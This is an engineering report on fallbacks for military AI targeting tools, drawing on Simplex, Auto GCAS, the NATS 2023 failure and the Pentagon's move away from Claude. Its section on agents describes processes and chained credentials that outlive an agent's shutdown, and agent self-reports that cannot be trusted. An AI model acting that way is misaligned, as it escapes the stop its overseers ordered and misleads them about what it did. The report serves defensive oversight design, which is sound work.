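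An accident can become unavoidable before a system has broken any safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no brakes could stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which are within every safety limit now, from recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while the system is still in a recoverable state.

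For the car, this is easy to calculate. If it is moving at speed v, its brakes slow it at rate a, and the wall is at distance d, it can still stop when:

v² ≤ 2 × a × d

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Suppose the decision module checks ten times a second. The car covers 2 metres between checks, so the module has to brake if the next 2 metres would leave it less than 25 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to engage, the module has to brake 10 metres earlier.

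For more complicated systems, engineers can calculate the whole recoverable region in advance and have the module check whether the next state lies inside it. Or the module can simulate the baseline controller from the next state and check that the simulated path stays safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that calculating the region may be intractable for complex systems, while a simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. A module that simulates can also store the last path that passed the check. If the baseline controller later fails to find a new path, the system can follow the stored one.

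Either way, the switch depends on knowing what the fallback can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the limit on any safe switching rule. Switching back from the fallback too early is also a risk, so *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the module wait until the system has settled under the fallback controller.

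### Run-time assurance and TR 5469

Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks a system during operation and overrides it when needed to keep it safe. ASTM International, a standards body, based its standard F3269 for uncrewed aircraft on Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues report that the standard's second edition also allows filters, which adjust a command instead of replacing the controller. A filter searches for the command closest to the desired one that keeps the system within its limits. If the program flying an aircraft commands a 40-degree turn but only 30 degrees is safe, the filter changes the command to 30 degrees.

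This design lets engineers put most of their effort into the simple parts. They don't have to repeat the safety verification each time they change the advanced controller, which would suit a military that wants to adopt new models within weeks. In current practice with conventional software, according to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), the complicated function may need to meet only level C if the monitor and the backup meet level A, the most demanding level of aviation assurance.

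The same paper doubts that this works as well for machine learning. The monitor has to either determine whether the model's outputs are right for its inputs or rely on the model to report its own errors. If engineers could write a simple program that ranked every set of images correctly, they wouldn't need the model. A model's reports of its own errors are also unreliable, for the reasons in the previous section.

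The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three designs that can work separately or together. The examples below apply them to the brigade headquarters with the vehicle-ranking tool.

| Design | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a problem and switch to a backup without AI | A monitor closes the tool, and a program sorts detections by distance | The monitor may not recognise the problem |
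| Supervise the AI with fixed limits | A program holds back any target on the list of protected sites | It catches only errors that a rule can describe |
| Run several AI components and compare or combine them | Three models rank the same images | All three may make the same error |

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies these designs to an advisory tool for operators in a refuelling control room. The operators act as the supervisor, and a separate component monitors the AI. According to the paper, a safety backup is unnecessary because the AI is not part of a safety function. That is reasonable as long as the operators don't come to depend on the tool. The same argument doesn't work for a headquarters that has planned its operations around a tool's speed.

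Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish a recovery controller, which handles an emergency and returns control as soon as possible, from a reversionary controller, which takes over for the rest of the job. A headquarters usually needs the reversionary kind, because switching to ranking targets by hand for ten seconds would achieve nothing. But the best-documented military example is a recovery controller.

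### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Here the pilot is the advanced controller and the software is the fallback.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor told him three times over the radio to recover, and cockpit warnings sounded. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

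The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It starts the recovery when that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain. On the F-16 the recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The pilot can interrupt the recovery, start it manually, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying or turn the system off.

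The collision avoidance system's designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". This order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

To decide what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that remaining, it isn't interfering, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

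The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated, so the count may be higher now. The laboratory says 75 percent of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The system was extended to the F-35 in 2019. Air Combat Command describes a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft and an effort to combine the two systems.

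### A gate between the AI and its users

A headquarters can't copy the trigger that the F-16's Auto GCAS uses to start a recovery. Auto GCAS has a terrain map, the equations of flight and a manoeuvre that pilots already know. No equation gives the distance between a target list and a wrongful strike, so a headquarters usually can't compute a recoverable region. For example, a nomination that marks a milk tanker as a rocket launcher is already wrong when the tool produces it.

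People can still recover from the error as long as somebody can stop the strike. The switch should therefore control where the advice goes. Engineers can build it as a gate, a small conventional program between the AI and the people or systems that receive its output.

In normal operation, the tool sends each nomination to the gate. The gate checks the current mode and a few fixed rules, adds a label and forwards the nomination to an analyst. When a fallback starts, the gate holds all new nominations and connects the analysts to the fallback channel. In a restricted mode, it might forward nominations from one sensor and hold the rest.

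The gate protects people only if all of the tool's output passes through it. A ranking tool may also write to a shared folder, post to a chat channel and send data to a route-planning program. The designers need to find each of these paths and either close it or send it through the gate. Links to other software deserve the most attention because no person reads what passes along them.

The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes similar parts. Its "AI mode switcher", which it compares to a kill switch, lets users turn the AI component on and off during operation. A built-in guard lets the component run only in predefined conditions. In critical situations, a human expert can review a decision before anyone carries it out.

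Unlike a kill switch, a gate lets the AI keep running behind it while engineers study the fault. But if an intruder controls the AI, or the AI can act through other software, the staff should stop the program as well as close the gate.

A single gate at the tool's exit may be too early in the chain. The example headquarters receives 40 nominations an hour. If the monitor takes 15 minutes to detect a fault and the switch takes another 10, the tool will already have sent out about 17 nominations, about 3 of them wrong. A gate at the tool's exit can't stop these, but review and approval take 42 minutes, so a second gate at the point where the headquarters issues strike orders could still hold all of them. It would also hold sound nominations from before the fault, and the staff would have to sort them.

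The fallback channel should be ready before anyone needs it. In Simplex, the baseline controller calculates its response continuously, even when the advanced controller is running the system. A headquarters can keep an earlier model loaded and receiving live data, or keep raw radar plots on a spare screen. If the earlier model takes 20 minutes to start, about 13 detections will arrive before it is ready.

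Two monitors may trigger different fallbacks at once. Suppose one alarm restricts the tool to images from drone A and another restricts it to images from drone B. Applying only one restriction would leave a suspect feed in use. An aircraft about to hit both the ground and another aircraft has the same problem. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and a more demanding one that looks for a manoeuvre to avoid both. A gate can apply both restrictions, which in this case closes the tool because neither feed is still allowed.

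Engineers also have to decide when the switch must not operate. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery during a landing or aerial refuelling. An air defence crew might similarly let the software finish guiding a missile already in flight before changing mode, unless the guidance is suspect.

### Loss of signal, latching and mode displays

A stop command sent over a network will not arrive if the network is down. A safer design would keep the gate open only while it receives a regular signal. The duty officer's console could send a permit every 10 seconds, and the gate could close after 30 seconds without one. A cut cable, a crashed console or a deliberate stop would then close the gate. Train air brakes work on the same principle, so a burst pipe stops the train just as the driver's brake does.

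This makes it easier for an enemy to cause a fallback by jamming the link, so the console and the gate should be on the same local wiring where possible. The fallback channel shouldn't need a permit.

Closing isn't always the right response to a lost signal. If a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS fails, the software does not start a recovery, because bad data could lead it to fly the aircraft into the ground. It leaves the flying to the pilot, who is normally conscious. A missile warning display that loses the permit should remove the AI's assessments but keep the raw radar tracks on the screen.

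The designers must also choose between a latched and an unlatched switch. An unlatched switch returns to normal as soon as the alarm clears, whereas a latched one waits for a separate condition, such as a set time or an operator's decision. Auto GCAS stays latched only until the aircraft is clear of the ground, a condition its computer can calculate.

A headquarters should usually latch the gate shut until a named person reopens it. An alarm may stop because the drone has flown back over familiar desert, even though the model is still faulty. The latch should survive a restart, or someone could reopen the gate by rebooting the computer. Automatic reopening may be acceptable after a brief network dropout, provided the gate latches if the dropouts continue.

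Everyone who uses the output needs to know which mode the system is in. Auto GCAS notifies the pilot when a recovery starts and when it ends. A headquarters could show "AI rankings off since 14:10; manual list in use" on every screen and print the mode on every exported list. When the gate closes, the display should remove the old rankings or clearly mark them as out of date, because a frozen list can look like a live one. If a remote screen loses its connection, it should show "mode unknown" rather than the last mode it received.

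### Agents that delegate work

A gate is harder to build around an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps and can use other software. Suppose an officer asks an agent to prepare strike options. The agent starts one process to search images, another to check munitions stocks and a third to send requests to other units. If the officer closes the agent's window, all three processes may keep running.

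The headquarters therefore has to revoke the authority of the agent and every process it started. First it should stop issuing credentials, the digital keys that let programs use other software. Then it should cancel existing credentials, remove queued and scheduled jobs, and set the receiving systems to reject any further requests. This last step is needed because a request may already be waiting at a receiving system when the agent stops.

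Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage if this procedure misses something. But suppose each process can give the next one a fresh ten-minute credential. The agent could pass on work just before its own credential expires, and the process it starts could do the same. A chain of three could keep some authority for up to 30 minutes after the headquarters stopped renewing the agent's credential. If no credential can outlast the one it came from, the limit stays at ten minutes.

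To confirm that everything has stopped, staff should check records that the agent can't change, such as the logs of the service that issues credentials and of the systems that accept requests. The agent's own statement is not good evidence, because the agent may have lost track of a process or its report may be as faulty as its advice. If the agent lists six processes and the issuing service lists seven, staff should find the seventh before they declare the system stopped. They should also check that no system accepted a request after the cut-off time.

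### What the tool and its fallback share

A fallback is useless if whatever disables the tool also disables the fallback. Even the original form of Simplex has this weakness. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), Simplex in that form protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If an operating system fault crashes the baseline controller or the decision module, the system loses its protection.

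To find such weaknesses, a team can list everything the tool needs in order to work and everything the fallback needs, then look for items on both lists. These are some likely ones:

| Shared item | How it disables both | More independent option |
|---|---|---|
| Drone feed | Both use the same faked or stale image | Radar or observers on the ground |
| Network | Staff lose contact with both | Local copies and a separate radio |
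| Cloud host | Both models stop | A computer in the headquarters |
| Login service | Staff can't open either one | Local accounts that work offline |
| Supplier | Staff lose support or permission for both | Another supplier or government-owned software |

The gate and the monitors need the same check. If a gate runs on the same cloud host as the tool, an outage there stops the AI's output and may also prevent the gate from connecting the staff to the fallback. A monitor that reads the drone feed through the tool's own software will miss any corruption in that software.

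Full independence is expensive. A second set of drones would cost far more than a second copy of the software, and a computer in the headquarters may be able to run only a smaller model. A team can leave some things shared, but it should know which ones. It should also have at least one slower alternative, such as paper maps and a telephone, that needs almost nothing on the list.

### The Pentagon and its dependence on Anthropic

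In 2026, the United States learned publicly about the risks of depending on a supplier. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, on classified government networks. Its model Claude later became part of the Maven targeting platform.

Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a supplier set limits. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology on 27 February 2026. The same day, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk.

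The military did not stop using Claude at once, and may not have been able to. A month later, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in the bombing campaign against Iran. EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*, a Czech account of BBC reporting, cited experts who said Claude was too closely tied into Maven for the military to remove it overnight.

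On 10 September, 195 days after the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". EuroZprávy.cz reports that the Pentagon has since confirmed that it no longer uses Claude, and that military officials and contractors said Claude had been in use until recently.

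The 195 days don't measure how fast the Pentagon could have switched in an emergency, because this was a planned migration and it chose to keep operations running. Still, they show that choosing a new supplier can come long before having a working fallback. A team that starts connecting a second model only after it loses the first may need months, whereas the example headquarters has 62 minutes between a fault and a possible death.

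Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier could fall behind. The department had already agreed, as of 1 May, to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He was defending his department's decision, and he gave no measurements.

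Two courts have reached different conclusions about related designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised functions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon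 și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

These rulings concern two risks for a fallback's designer: that a supplier will switch off the installed model, and that it will restrict the next version. Switching off an installed model requires access to it, which Lin found Anthropic did not have. A supplier can restrict the next version without that access, but the restrictions only take effect if the customer installs it. The customer can protect itself by keeping the old version and testing the new one before switching.

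However, an old version of Claude would not have helped here, because the customer's own government ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products. A fallback plan should therefore include at least one option that doesn't depend on the same supplier, even if that supplier is reliable and cannot interfere.

US allies also risk losing access to a model because of a US government decision. The US Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. A foreign headquarters that relied on either model could have lost it for those 18 days, even if the model was working properly.

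### Why a second model may not be enough

A model from another supplier is a good fallback when the first supplier withdraws, loses its contract or has an outage. It has to be connected, tested on the headquarters' own data and familiar to the staff. It should also run on a different host, because if the staff can reach both models only through Maven, a fault in Maven cuts off access to both.

A second model is a weaker fallback when the first gives wrong advice, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer (discussed in the previous section). This is probably in part because they learned from much of the same public text. If neither has seen many pictures of a new launcher, both may mistake it for a truck.

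This matters most when the staff switch because they suspect a subtle error. If the second model repeats the error, they may take the agreement as confirmation and trust the wrong target more. Where possible, the second model should receive different evidence, such as radar tracks instead of the suspect images. If there is no other evidence, the fallback should be something other than a trained model, such as fixed rules or analysts with the raw reports.

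## Handing the work to people

Most fallback plans eventually rely on people. If no second model is ready and fixed rules don't fit the task, the plan is to "revert to manual operation". If the staff can't keep up by hand, they have to slow the flow of incoming work, as British air traffic controllers did in August 2023.

### The flight-plan failure of 28 August 2023

Airlines file a plan for almost every flight. At Swanwick, a program run by NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, picks out the part of each route that crosses British airspace and sends it on for display to controllers. In a busy hour it processes about 800 plans.

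At 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the program found where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then looked for where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, did appear in the original plan. But there it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft appeared to leave British airspace before entering it.

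The program disconnected itself to keep apparently corrupt data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software because the backup was mainly meant for hardware faults.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. Swanwick had seven terminals for this, enough for their usual purpose of correcting the few plans the program rejected. Capacity fell from about 800 plans an hour to about 60. The control centre at Prestwick in Scotland also had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter complete plans.

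The controllers' system always held the next four hours of flight data. The data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height or route, and staff also had to type in these changes. NATS told the review that after about two hours there would be more changes than people could enter, so it had to restrict traffic well before the four hours ran out. In its own investigation, NATS found that some staff had expected restrictions only towards the end of the four hours.

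| Time | Event | Limit on flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems shut down | None |
| 11:00 | First restrictions begin | 360 |
| 12:30 | Stored data are about to run out | 60 |
| 13:00 | Restrictions tighten again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS starts to ease the restrictions | Rising |
| 18:03 | Last restriction ends | None |

More aircraft flew than these limits suggest. The limits did not apply to aircraft already in the air or coming from outside Europe, and staff exempted another 365 flights that they judged they could handle. About 75 percent of the day's planned flights operated.

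The repair took six hours, partly because the right people were not there. The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue and shut the program down again each time engineers reconnected it. The engineer qualified to do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Nobody contacted the software's supplier for more than four hours, and the supplier then found a solution in about 30 minutes.

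The fallback protected safety but lost most of the automated service. The review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. However, the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, including about £65 million for the airlines.

It was safe because NATS could keep aircraft on the ground. A headquarters can similarly postpone its own planned strikes, but it can't limit how many missiles the enemy fires.

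A much smaller fallback would have been enough at Swanwick. The review panel concluded that the program should have been designed to set aside the single bad flight plan. NATS had argued that the program could not tell whether one plan or many were affected, but in June 2024 it found that the 2018 version would have sent this plan to staff and carried on with the rest. A 2021 rewrite had left out the check that made this possible. The choice between handing over one item and handing over all of them also matters in a headquarters, because an analyst can check one doubtful detection in half an hour, but there are too few analysts to check every detection.

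### A backlog that never clears

In the example headquarters, 40 detections arrive each hour and eight analysts can work 16 of them by hand. The other 24 go unworked, which adds up to 144 after six hours.

Switching the AI back on stops the backlog from growing but doesn't clear it, because normal review only just keeps up with new nominations. The 144 old detections will still be unreviewed the next day unless something else changes.

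| Change after the AI returns | Spare reviews per hour | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| Each review takes 10 minutes instead of 12 | 8 | 18 hours |
| Two extra analysts join | 10 | 14 hours |
| New detections fall to 25 an hour | 15 | 10 hours |
| Two extra analysts join and triage removes 96 of the 144 | 10 | 5 hours |

Asking analysts to review faster seems to require the fewest resources, but hurried analysts will probably miss more of the AI's errors, which would be a bad tradeoff just after a fault.

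Some detections expire before anyone reviews them, which reduces the backlog. A mobile launcher seen at noon may have moved by two o'clock. If every detection expires after two hours and the analysts always take the newest first, no more than 48 live detections are waiting at any time. Expiry shortens the list, but the launchers are still in the field. Detections of fixed targets, such as ammunition stores, do not expire.

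Triage means sorting the detections quickly and working on the most urgent first. If sorting takes a minute per detection, it uses 40 of the team's 480 working minutes each hour and reduces the team's output from 16 nominations to about 14.7. That loss is worth accepting if sorting puts the launchers within range of friendly troops at the top. NATS did something similar when it gave priority to aircraft about to enter British airspace over flights that had not yet left.

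Other organisations can still have a backlog after the headquarters has cleared its own. On the evening of the flight-plan failure, NATS had spare capacity because airlines had already cancelled flights. At 20:30 it expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick instead of the usual 20 or so. Some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. Units that have cancelled missions because of a fallback may need days to reorganise, even if the headquarters recovers in an hour.

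### Bainbridge's argument

These calculations assume that the analysts can still do a nomination by hand in 30 minutes. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they might not be able to.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails. But people who only watch lose the skills they need to take over. Their manual technique deteriorates, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. And because they take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

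Operators who take over also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An analyst who has spent the morning approving the AI's nominations may know the list well but not the reports behind it. If each of the eight analysts needs 15 to 30 minutes to catch up, the team loses four to eight nominations at the start of the fallback.

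Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant have skills from running it by hand, which later generations will lack. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the ideal division of work in military AI as one where software handles technical and tactical details and people spend more time on strategic choices. By Bainbridge's argument, officers who never handle those details will not be able to take over that work from the software.

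Engineers can lose skills in the same way. The Civil Aviation Authority review warned that the expertise needed to maintain NATS's old flight-data systems would effectively be gone by 2030 because the people who had it were retiring.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. A commander could easily do the opposite and cut training for a tool that has worked perfectly for two years.

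### What experiments have measured

Recent military experiments have mostly measured whether people trust a tool's advice, and they do not show that soldiers simply obey it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target identification task. Each cadet gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task. The cadets were less than half as likely to trust the algorithm when it was wrong, according to Defense One (2026), and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

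This is encouraging, but the conditions were easier than those in a headquarters. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes. They also gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a ranking tool shows its answer first. The researchers say they cannot prove that military training caused the difference.

In an experiment with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, the main problem was too little trust in the AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a realistic replica of a targeting system and found strong algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to accept the system's advice, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the advice reduced this reluctance. These results come from the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). A project published by the Australian Army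 Research Centre also found, in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, that people did not always take the AI's data into account.

Excessive trust does occur in practice, though. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because of an entirely false intelligence report, which an analyst had used AI to produce. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the error. CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI, and a single case cannot show how often false reports get this far.

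The tool's record of accuracy may explain some of the difference. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That fits Bainbridge's argument, and it means a headquarters cannot assume its staff will stay as sceptical as they were in an experiment.

Trusting the tool too much or too little makes a handover worse. Staff who trust it too much switch late and keep using its wrong list when they work manually, while those who trust it too little may switch off a working tool.

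The best evidence on how people perform after AI help is withdrawn comes from outside the military. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months or so before its introduction, and in 22.4 percent in the three months or so after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, but a fall this soon after the introduction is still a warning.

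Some skills seem to last longer than others. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Analysts may similarly remember how to plot a grid reference but struggle to judge which of 40 detections matters most.

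Even moderate skill loss noticeably increases the backlog. If each nomination takes an analyst 40 minutes instead of 30, the team completes 12 an hour, and 168 detections are waiting after six hours.

Takeover times also vary widely between people. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A plan based on the average driver would give the slowest drivers too little time.

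A whole organisation takes much longer, because people have to tell one another what has happened. At Swanwick, 51 minutes passed before engineers told the senior air traffic supervisor about the fault. The supervisors met to plan restrictions after 88 minutes, and the restrictions took effect after 148. NATS had stored data to cover the delay. In the example headquarters, a wrong nomination can kill someone after 62 minutes, so a meeting at 88 minutes would be too late.

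People can also be at their desks without being in control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, draws on NATO research to list what control requires, including enough time, an accurate understanding of the situation and an understanding of the system. People who lack these have only "nominal" control. That could be true of a team that takes over 144 detections without any background on them, even though it formally makes every decision.

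### Keeping people ready, and the cost

The most obvious remedy is to keep enough staff. To handle 40 detections an hour by hand, the headquarters would need 20 analysts on duty, 12 more than it has. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. The 12 extra posts would therefore need about 50 people, before allowing for leave and sickness.

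NATS similarly told the review that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to provide 80 percent of the program's capacity by hand during the busiest seven months of the year. It also expected so much typing to cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that the expense was not justified on either safety or cost grounds.

The financial case alone is closer than that conclusion suggests. The failure cost as much as employing the extra staff for seven to nine years, and it happened after the program had been in service for about five. But one failure is not enough to estimate a rate, and the extra staff would not have prevented the whole loss. NATS would also have paid for the staff, while most of the benefit would have gone to airlines and passengers. A headquarters should likewise check whether the unit that pays for spare analysts is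 the one that needs the target list.

Staff who only wait for a failure can also lose their skills. NATS considered keeping more specialist engineers on site at all times, which would have taken 102 extra people and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. It warned that these engineers might struggle to stay expert, because they would miss the project work through which its engineers normally learn the systems.

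Regularly working without the AI is a better way for analysts to keep their skills, and British rules already call training for fallback "essential". Suppose analysts work one detection in ten by hand before they see the AI's answer. The average time per nomination rises from 12 minutes to 13.8, so the team handles about 35 an hour instead of 40. One extra analyst would nearly make up the difference. The headquarters can also regularly compare its analysts' answers with the AI's, which could reveal a fault in either.

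Practice is even less disruptive in quiet hours. When 16 or fewer detections arrive in an hour, the team can work all of them by hand without creating a backlog, though it will make a few more errors than the working AI and its reviewers would let through. Practice on quiet nights does not prepare people for a busy one, so some of it has to take place under pressure.

People also need information they can use by hand. Every hour, the headquarters could export the current reports, with times, grid references and sources, in a format that opens without the AI, and use them to keep a map up to date. The export should contain the original reports as well as the AI's ranking, because a faulty ranking may be the reason for the fallback. An hourly export is on average 30 minutes old when the system fails. The staff also need to know how quickly the information goes out of date, which some NATS staff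 did not know.

The last remedy is to slow the operation down. Commanders can decide in advance which missions to postpone when capacity falls to 16 nominations an hour, as NATS did when it reduced traffic in steps. Boardman and McNeish note that supervision can exceed human abilities, and that people may then have to exercise control beforehand, for example by setting limits and conditions for aborting. A slower operation gives the enemy time to move or attack, but warning units early reduces this disadvantage. Airlines complained that they heard about the flight-plan failure too late to prepare, and NATS replied that warnings about problems it then fixed quickly could cause needless disruption. Units that depend on a target list would probably prefer the occasional false warning.

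### The commander's objection

A commander can reasonably object that keeping manual capacity gives up much of the saving that justified the AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a comparison in which a 20-person cell using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. A force that adopted Maven would be unlikely to keep 2,000 people in case it failed. The NATS review supports the commander's objection, since its panel rejected full manual capacity even though the system's failure had just disrupted hundreds of thousands of journeys.

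But a headquarters only needs to do by hand the work that can't wait. Suppose 10 of the 40 detections an hour are launchers within range of friendly troops. Five analysts can work those by hand, and the headquarters already has eight. They still have to find the ten without the AI, which takes practice. If analysts work one detection in ten by hand every day, the headquarters needs about 9.2 analysts instead of 8. Doing everything by hand would take 20, so the practice gives up about a tenth of the 12 analysts the AI saves.

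This reply is weaker for the Maven cell. If output depended only on the number of people, 20 people working by hand would do about 1 percent of the work. The comparison is crude, because the two cells worked in different wars and the larger figure counts support staff, but no realistic amount of practice would close a gap that large. Such a cell would need an intermediate fallback, such as an earlier model or fixed rules, and could handle only the few most urgent targets by hand.

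If the commander still decides that a manual reserve takes too many resources, the plan should give the rate the staff can sustain, such as 16 nominations an hour for the next two shifts, and list the missions that will stop when the AI does. It should not name "manual operation" as the safe state.

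## Recalling bad advice and returning to service

A gate stops new output, but while the staff work by hand, other people may still be acting on the tool's earlier advice. Somebody has to find the suspect advice and reach everyone who has it before they act on it.

### Tracing the suspect items

Suppose a fault begins at 14:00 and the example headquarters closes its gate at 14:25. The staff don't yet know when the fault began. Their last evidence that the tool worked is a test image it ranked correctly at 13:30, so they have to suspect all its advice since then.

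How much they have to recheck depends on what the label on each nomination records. The table applies to a shift that began at 08:00, with two sensors that supply equal numbers of detections and only one of them faulty.

| What the label records | Nominations to recheck | Time for eight analysts by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Only that AI was involved | 257 | 16 hours |
| The time as well | 37 | 2.3 hours |
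| The time and the sensor | 18 | 1.1 hours |

Britain's JSP 936 requires only the first kind of label, which will become less useful as AI spreads, because a label on nearly every report doesn't narrow the search. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years.

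A better label would give the model and its version, the time, and the origin and age of each input. Each item should have its own label, because an analyst who copies one line into a briefing slide won't copy the document's label with it. If each item also has its own number, and each new product lists the numbers of the items that went into it, staff can trace a bad sensor to everything that used it and a doubtful sentence back to its sources.

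Recalling bad advice matters most when other products reuse it. Suppose target nomination 217 wrongly places a rocket launcher at a crossroads, and the evening intelligence summary repeats the error. The next day, an analyst could cite the summary as a second source for the launcher, even though the nomination and the summary both rely on the same bad image.

### Reaching people before they act

The headquarters also needs a list of recipients. The gate can record every person, unit and program it forwards an item to. It can't record a telephone call or a printed copy, so anyone who passes advice on that way has to note it and pass on any recall.

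Each action that follows from a nomination has a last moment at which somebody can still cancel it. Here is where nomination 217 might have gone after it left the tool at 14:00:

| Recipient | Resulting action | Last moment to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery battery with permission to fire at launchers | Fires at 14:35 | 14:35 |
| The headquarters' own strike team | Strike lands at 15:02 | 15:00, when the aircraft releases its bomb |
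| Helicopter unit | Takes off at 14:50 on a route that avoids the "launcher" | 15:05, when it reaches the detour |
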